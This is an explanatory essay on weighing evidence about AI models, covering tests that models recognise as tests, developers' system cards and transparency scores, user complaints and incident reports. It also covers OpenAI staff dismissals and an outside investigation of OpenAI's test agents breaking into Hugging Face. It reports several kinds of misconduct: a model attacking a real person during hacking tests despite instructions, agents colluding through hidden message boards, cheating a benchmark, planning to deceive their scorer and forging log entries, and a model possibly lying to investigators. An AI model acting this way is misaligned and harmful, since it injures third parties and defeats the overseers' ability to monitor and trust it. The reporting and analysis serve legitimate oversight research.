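In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16, it attacked in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

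They think the model was probably using a form of motivated reasoning, because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let it continue. As with the personality questionnaires, Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its behaviour.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the other six in 8% or fewer. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

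Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement in those last two figures would carry over to real use, because Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 had raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful on the real internet than its figure suggests, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' results were fabricated.

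The investigators still recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says that nothing is real. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was not real, and some models suspect during ordinary use that they are in a simulation.

### Building tests from real use

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to make it resemble ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised tasks that staff at their institute had given Claude Code, a programming assistant, and had another model recreate them in a simulated workplace. When the models under test compared these simulations with records of the real sessions, most did worse than chance at identifying the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

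The method worked less well for the behaviour the institute wanted to study, sabotage of AI safety research. The models could still tell those scenarios from real sessions, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less than an unconvincing simulation would, because the test still represents real work fairly if sensitive tasks arouse the same suspicion there. But few models do such work yet, so there is little real use to compare the test with.

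UK AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. It acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch such a model.

OpenAI's method of having a new model continue real conversations goes further, because a real user wrote the requests. But Li and colleagues found that regenerating as many as nine messages at the end of a conversation did not remove traces of the original model. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested, which a developer can supply more easily than an outsider.

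### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activity could reveal that it has recognised a test even when it does not say so. To check whether such methods work, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B that adds the symbol § to its answer when it takes a prompt for an evaluation, but rarely mentions the suspicion in its written reasoning. When the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated, it used the symbol in less than 1% of answers.

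They tried three kinds of method for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. On one set, all three were close to guessing.

The symbol is an imperfect guide to recognition, though. The model used it on 99.7% of the questions in a standard multiple-choice examination but on only 5% of the requests in a well-known safety benchmark. Its use therefore depends mainly on whether a prompt looks like an examination question, and the methods might do better or worse at detecting suspicion of a safety test. Until someone validates them for that purpose, an internal reading that shows no sign of recognition is weak evidence that a model mistook a test for ordinary use.

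### Comparing the test with monitored use

The West Virginia researchers found the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A developer can similarly compare a model's test results with records of its behaviour after release, as OpenAI does with its predictions. This is the only one of the three responses based on direct observation of behaviour in use.

Reviewing records of real use has to wait until people are using the model, and it depends on noticing misconduct in the records. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic examined a similar incident of its own and concluded that its automated monitor for such records would probably have missed it, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

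Somebody must also decide which records count as ordinary use. A chatbot may behave well with office workers and badly with lonely teenagers, so the choice can determine the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that if the developer alone chooses, the audit may approve what it already planned to do. They want independent auditors to take part, but those auditors would need to see real conversations, which developers seldom share with outsiders, whereas the West Virginia researchers needed only the cars and their own instruments.

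## What developers' documents are worth

Developers hold most of the evidence outsiders want, including full test results, training data and records of real conversations. They also earn money when people trust their products, and readers of their documents have to bear this in mind.

### What each kind of document claims

Developers' documents have a precedent in manufacturing, the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that a component, such as a computer chip, meets a named standard. In 2019 researchers at IBM proposed a similar document for AI services, the FactSheet, and a team led by Margaret Mitchell proposed the model card, a short account of what a model is for, how well it performs and where people should not use it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "system card" to a 2022 proposal for explaining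 how the parts of a complex system work together. Developers now use the term for the long reports they issue with new models.

Two other kinds of document describe a company's intentions. A safety framework sets out the precautions the company will take if a model becomes capable of serious harm, and a behaviour specification describes how its models should act.

| Document | What the developer claims | What would show the claim to be false |
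|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration | The component meets this standard | A measurement outside the standard's limits |
| Model card | The model performs this well on these tasks | A rerun of the test with a different result |
| System card | We ran these tests and found these risks | The developer's own records, or a rerun |
| Safety framework | We will take these precautions at this level of danger | A release without the precautions |
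| Behaviour specification | The model ought to act like this | Nothing the model does |

A developer can revise the commitments in its safety framework. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for two dangers: automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons. So before comparing two of the company's verdicts, a reader has to check that both refer to the same threshold.

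### How closely models follow their specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, including which requests to refuse and what to do when instructions conflict. If a model breaks one of these rules, the training has fallen short, but that doesn't make the document a less accurate statement of what the developer wanted. For example, the Model Spec already had a rule against flattering users when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for flattery.

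Researchers have begun to measure how closely models follow their developers' specifications. SpecEval, a 2025 audit by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from those specifications. A program wrote prompts to test each statement, and the developer's own models judged the answers. This method is lenient because a model and a judge from the same company may misread a rule in the same way, but the audit still found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

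Some misbehaviour comes from the specification itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, also from 2025, put twelve models in situations where they had to choose between two legitimate principles, and the models' responses diverged widely in more than 70,000 of them. Many of these cases exposed rules that contradicted each other or could be read in several ways. If a specification requires a model both to respect a user's choices and to protect the user from harm, two models can each follow it and give opposite advice.

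*How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026) suggests that newer models follow them much better. The researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and had an automated auditor try to make models violate them over several turns of conversation. Violations fell from about 15% of the statements for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had not trained on the document, to about 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of the improvement may come from newer models recognising that they are being tested. Even so, the hospital considering a chatbot now has more reason than in 2025 to expect the model to broadly follow its specification. The hospital still needs to know whether the specification covers its situation, and whether the vendor's system prompt has changed the model's behaviour.

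### Where information drops out

A system card is based on the developer's own tests, and information can be lost well before anyone summarises the results. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, an outside commentary, praises the card's candour but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. Much of the grading, for instance, was done by models from the same family as the one being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, and any fault they all overlook will be missing from the records.

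The company then chooses which results to publish. Suppose a sound model passes any one test 90% of the time, an unsound one passes 50% of the time, and the tests are independent.

| What the developer did | If sound | If unsound | Ratio | Confidence, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named one test in advance and reports a pass | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Ran six tests and reports one pass | Almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 | Just over 50% |
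| Ran six tests and reports six passes | 53% | 1.6% | 34 | 97% |

An unsound model fails all six tests only once in 64 attempts, so its developer will almost always have a pass to report. The first two developers would publish the same sentence, "our model passed this test", and a reader could not tell which of them had written it. A developer can remove the doubt by committing to a list of tests before running them. If it hasn't done so, a reader can compare the company's successive system cards and ask about any test that no longer appears.

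Developers sometimes mention a test but leave out the result. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* complains that Anthropic did this several times in a 150-page model card. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that developers rarely report their leading models' results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which measure properties such as fairness and privacy.

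Legal and security reviews remove more from these documents. Some cuts protect the public, since the details of a biological test might help someone make a weapon, and others protect the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that developers say little about training data partly because copyright holders are suing them, and little about risks because an admission could help a customer who sues after being harmed. Anthropic's redacted August *Risk Report* includes a section on the scope of the redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

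People make mistakes when they condense long documents. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" while the detailed section gave it as "very low". This error made the models look more dangerous than the company believed, so self-interest does not explain it. In the same correction, Anthropic withdrew its description of a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added that it had rerun 11 problems after removing leaked answers and that the model still solved eight. A public list of corrections is a reason to trust a developer more, but people who read only the first version won't see it.

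Documents also go out of date. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, observe that developers who change a model's capabilities, training or safeguards rarely update its documentation. A customer may then read an accurate account of a version the company no longer offers.

### When to believe an interested party

A used-car dealer who says a car runs beautifully has told the buyer almost nothing. If he says a particular garage fitted a new clutch in March, the buyer can call the garage to check. If he puts a guarantee in writing, a false statement will cost him money. If he says the heater doesn't work, the buyer can believe him without checking.

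AI developers often make specific claims that nobody else can check. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published evaluations of what their main model could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat them. Only IBM released them for its evaluations of risk. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Some models remembered answers to problems in SWE-bench Verified.

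Developers can face financial penalties for some false statements under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's design, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies have the power to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

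The law forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, such as mass deaths, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These developers must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of these larger companies lies, omits a required document or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

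The maximum fine under SB 53 is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it. The fine alone would probably not deter a company that expected to gain more than that from a false statement. An official finding that it had lied would cost it much more, in lawsuits and lost customers. But the law covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not penalize a developer for exaggerating how well its chatbot translates leases. It also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a vague promise is hard to break. Singer and colleagues expect early decisions, including how detailed the frameworks must be, to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

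Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, discloses weaknesses in the company's own product. In tests of the model as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. In longer conversations, it handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse than its predecessor, Opus 5. It was also slightly more likely to give a harmful answer to a single question, mainly about illegal drugs.

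These statements are credible because they do nothing to help sell the model, but they still need careful reading. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so customers may see fewer harmful acts than the tests suggest. The model also helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate, and a tendency to comply may explain both this and the harmful acts. A company can also admit small faults to make its larger claims more believable. Some warnings also serve as advertisements. For example, a statement that a model has become better at finding software weaknesses will attract security firms as well as worry regulators.

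Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. This too counts against the company, though the old rating would have been hard to keep once the incidents were public.

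Many customers will see only the announcement. The safety paragraph at the start of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model on the company's automated audit of behaviour, and better resistance to instructions hidden in the text a model reads. It concedes that the testing has limits, but it mentions neither the low refusal rate nor the decline on surveillance requests, so these customers miss the findings they have most reason to believe.

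### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they reveal about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of 13 companies. The questions covered what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people independently decided whether each disclosure earned its point, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

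The average score on the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
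| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power used in training | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release and version changes | 69% |

Companies disclose least about what outsiders have the most trouble finding out for themselves. For example, outsiders can test a released model's arithmetic, but they can't count how many people ask it for medical advice.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points in 2025, after rising from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. But the researchers had rewritten the questions and made several of them stricter. Of the 100 questions in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. A company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost many points.

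Other evidence does suggest a real decline. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Under the same new questions, Meta lost 29 points and Amazon lost two, while IBM and Writer gained. Companies probably did become less open overall, but we can't tell by how much from the two averages. No newer edition seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 results as the latest.

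Any such score depends on the questions asked. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade public documentation on a scale that gives the most weight to safety tests and dangerous capabilities, and xAI scored about 80%. The Index gave the company 14 points, but it includes much more about data, computing power and company practices, and it covered an earlier model. A developer can quote whichever figure it prefers. Neither score measures whether the disclosures are true or the model is good, so a company could score 95 by thoroughly documenting a poor model.

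### What developers test and what outsiders test

Reuel and colleagues compared what developers publish at release with what appears afterwards. They examined 186 reports by developers and 248 later sources for evidence on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders.

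The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may come from how the studies were selected, because outside studies found by literature search had to be peer-reviewed and the developers' reports did not. The comparison also leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which take up much of developers' system cards.

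Independent testing can't fill every gap in what developers publish. A university can test whether a chatbot gives worse answers to questions in Yoruba than in English, but only the developer knows where the training data came from or what it paid its moderators. In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that they give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

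### One model with two scores

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in the other. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between good models.

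The difference came from the software around the model. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard set-up, which does not depend on the developer and is used for like-for-like comparisons. It got the higher score with an adapted set-up that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the text available to Astra as it works. A version includes the settings and tools as well as the weights, so ARC Prize had tested two versions on the same day, and the 37-point difference does not show that the model improved.

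OpenAI's statement is true of the adapted set-up. In the standard one, Astra missed more than a third of the points, so the benchmark could still distinguish it from a better model. Anyone comparing the strength of different companies' models should use the 62.7%, because comparing 99.9% with a rival's standard score would credit Astra with the effect of the extra software. A customer whose product includes OpenAI's features has good reason to use the 99.9%. A firm that builds its own software around Astra can't assume it will get either score.

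The announcement was specific and an outside body had run the tests, which are two marks of a credible statement. It could still mislead a reader, because the word "saturates" leaves out the condition under which it is true. For any striking score, it helps to know who designed the software around the model and whether the same model has another score without it.

### Who can use the documents

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, see little reason to believe that the public could interpret AI documentation, so they reject the comparison its supporters sometimes make with nutrition labels on food. Most people also never choose the AI systems that affect them. Someone whose bank turns down her loan application may not know that a model scored it, and even with training she could not assess every such system she encounters.

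Knowles and Richards conclude that the public places its trust in the rules, inspectors and penalties around AI as a whole, and hardly at all in individual systems. Airline passengers trust aircraft in the same way, without reading maintenance logs. On this view, documents are for expert auditors, who can use them to judge a system and need the power to enforce that judgement. The public needs to know that these auditors exist and that they remove bad systems. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a system's workings to the public could reduce trust, by implying that people have to understand AI to be safe from it.

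The argument fits the loan applicant better than the translator. Since 2021, many people have started using chatbots, which they choose knowingly and can stop using, and such users can learn something from a system card. Knowles and Richards base their claim that public explanations damage trust on theory and offer no experiment to support it. Richards also worked at IBM, which had developed FactSheets and so had an interest in the demand for such documents. But Knowles and Richards are right that a document protects few people if nobody with authority reads it, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

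Even experts have trouble comparing documents. In 100 model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names, and information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. Knowles and Richards add that an AI component's documentation gives little information about the system that contains it. For example, a hospital's staff might catch a biased model's errors, while a service built around a sound model might send its warnings to an inbox that nobody reads.

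The translator can still learn something useful from a system card in half an hour. She can check that it covers the version she is using, search it for Portuguese and for tests that resemble her work, and look for results that are worse than the previous model's. If she finds no test of legal translation, the card gives her no reason to shorten her own trial.

The hospital can ask for more than the vendor has published, and should do so before signing a contract. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers respond when a disclosure affects a sale. The three highest scorers in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which also supports this. A regulator may be able to see the unpublished text. Under SB 53, a company that redacts its safety documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

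## Reports from users, staff and outside evaluators

A translator might hear from a colleague that a chatbot drops footnotes. Unlike the developer, the colleague isn't selling the chatbot, and in a year of using it she has seen far more of its work than a short trial could cover. But she hasn't counted how often footnotes go missing, and she can't tell whether the cause is the model, the product or the way she pastes in her documents. Employees and outside evaluators can often see causes that she can't, but they depend on the developer, which can dismiss an employee or deny an evaluator access.

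### What Claude's users noticed

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post by one such user, lists clumsier code edits, lost context and contradictions. Anthropic began investigating in late August, and its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the hardware and software that run its models. The models' names did not change, so a customer who relied on the name would have expected no change in quality.

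| Fault | Dates in 2025 | What went wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, fix from 4 September | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| New code set off an old compiler fault | Late August to 12 September | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

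The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Users who disagreed about whether Claude had got worse could both be right, because the problem affected some users more than others. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones, so one person could get bad answers repeatedly while her colleague noticed nothing. Among customers who used Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud service, the problem affected fewer than four in a million requests.

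Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The company did not run its regular evaluations continuously on the live servers, where the misrouting happened. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

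### Why complaints are hard to read

People complain about a popular chatbot even when nothing has changed, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the August reports from the usual ones. Suppose that users normally find 5% of answers bad, and that a misrouted request has a 50% chance of getting a bad answer. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the share of bad answers rises only to about 5.4%, which is hard to notice among the usual complaints. With 16% misrouted, it rises to 12.2%, and complaints might more than double.

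A benchmark would have done no better at the start. With 500 independent questions and a normal error rate of 5%, its standard error is about 1 percentage point, which is too large to reliably detect a 0.4-point rise in the error rate.

Some complaints are also stronger evidence than others. Users post that Claude has become stupid almost as often in good months as in bad ones, so such a post is weak evidence of a fault, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A single screenshot of a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is strong evidence, because a working system almost never produces one. According to Anthropic, reports of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour helped its engineers isolate the causes. They reversed the faulty code for Opus 3 after noticing that users' complaints about that model were consistent with the compiler fault.

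Users could tell that the answers had got worse, but not why. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but its customers could not check this. Anthropic itself did not connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the change it had made to its servers that day.

The episode is also a poor guide to how often such complaints are justified. It became well known because the users were right, whereas a wave of unfounded complaints leaves nothing to publish. The translator can learn more by asking her colleague for one of the documents that lost its footnotes, and by asking when it happened and which product the colleague was using. She can then try the same document herself.

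### What incident databases add and omit

Some harms are reported one at a time, in different places, and nobody connects them. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather news stories and other accounts of harm and group them by event. The hospital considering a chatbot could search one for incidents involving medical advice and find kinds of failure it had not thought to test for.

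An entry shows that a failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody files a report when a conversation goes well. If one chatbot has ten entries from 100 million conversations and another has two from 5 million, the second looks safer in the database, although its rate of reported incidents is four times as high. A database also omits harm that nobody noticed or that was too slight to report. The Claude faults probably produced many slightly worse answers, hardly any of which would have counted as incidents.

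Many incidents also happen inside companies, before the public can use the model. METR had documented dozens of these across the major AI companies by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation. A developer knows how many times it ran a model, so it could use its log to calculate how often incidents occur, a rate that public databases lack.

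Without a shared log, the public relies on whoever chooses to count incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it depends on what the state counted as an incident.

### What staff know and what it costs to tell

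An employee may know things that testing the model would not reveal, such as that a manager dropped an awkward result from a system card or that the company's monitoring software does not cover every team. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model.

Employees have reasons to keep quiet. They have usually promised confidentiality, they often own shares in the company, and other employers may avoid hiring someone who has criticised a previous employer. These pressures make public criticism by a current employee more credible, because she risks her income by speaking. Someone who has lost her job has less to fear, but she may have a grievance and can no longer see what the company is doing.

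In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that one of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of the staff at such companies. The letter is good evidence that many insiders were worried, but weaker evidence of what worried them, since people who sign the same letter may not have seen the same things. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, or agreed but preferred not to sign.

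### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them the week before. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for the outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to examine it.

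KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) covers the reasons three fired researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

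OpenAI says the three repeatedly broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company said its own investigation had confirmed this. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators, and added that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

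Both accounts suggest that Korbak's and Balesni's dealings with outsiders were part of the complaint against them, but they differ on whether those dealings broke a rule and whether the rule was the real reason. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Outsiders could judge this better if they knew what information the researchers were accused of mishandling and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, but OpenAI has kept the details private and the researchers say they never received them.

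Whoever is right, the dismissals affect what outsiders can infer from the silence of OpenAI's remaining staff. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Suppose that when a company has a serious hidden problem, there is an 80% chance that an employee will say so publicly, and that nobody raises a false alarm. Silence is then five times as likely at a company without such a problem as at a company with one, so it raises an outsider's confidence that there is no such problem from 50% to 83%. If fear cuts the chance of someone speaking to 20%, the same silence raises that confidence only to 56%.

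### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outsiders could find out about the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who joined them under contract.

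The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while looking they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

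OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They expected an automated scorer to read the records of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

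The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's first account as a break-in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. As they understood it, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. This matters for preventing a repeat, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

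OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July and gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. It had selected these records by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to miss agents that had used the message board but not attacked anyone. The investigators pointed out such gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

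They then checked how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the records for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but records of only slightly more than 90% of the activity itself, because many records had gaps.

The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not have learned this from their data, which included almost no records from before 7 July.

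### What the investigators could not establish

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with Wijk and colleagues. The questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also did not cover the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the company's safeguards, or its plans to fix those safeguards. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had withdrawn after the attack, so the investigators could not query it or run new experiments on it.

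The records were also too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that powered the other 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, the analysing agent did not make clear that another agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. Other analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data or reported nonexistent differences between datasets. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

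Even the records were not fully reliable, since at least 96 contained false entries that showed an agent running one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the study was incomplete because the visits were short and it relied on AI. The criticism is fair, and the study describes itself as brief, but these weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message board is direct evidence that the agents communicated and organised an attack, and anyone who read a sample of the messages could confirm this. Claims about why the agents acted deserve less confidence because they depend more on the agents' written reasoning and on summaries by an unreliable model.

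### Payment, redactions and the next invitation

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000 over six days, and used one of them to analyse OpenAI's records.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except an outline of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The report states at the front that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This statement is valuable because readers cannot otherwise tell a harmless deletion from one that hides the main finding.

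Evaluators who take no money from companies still need those companies to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging developers from letting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The facts in such a report are probably sound, but its tone is probably somewhat gentler than if the evaluators had not needed future access.

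The admission makes sense because evaluators are in a weak position. NPR describes their relationship with developers as lopsided, with no uniform rules for evaluators to rely on. Most are small non-profits, according to CNBC, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told the broadcaster that they lack a viable business model. They need money to employ enough people to read the records, but taking it from developers gives them a reason to please developers.

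In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings that August. A rival developer has skilled staff and existing tests, and its income does not depend on the other company's goodwill. But it may gain from making a competitor look bad, or it may go easy on a competitor that is about to publish results on the rival's own models. Exchanges like this are therefore most useful when both sides publish enough for a third party to repeat the tests.

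### The pledges of September 2026

OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so testing the model shortly before release would not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research used the incident to argue that evaluators need to work inside a company, with the same access as employees, while it trains its models.

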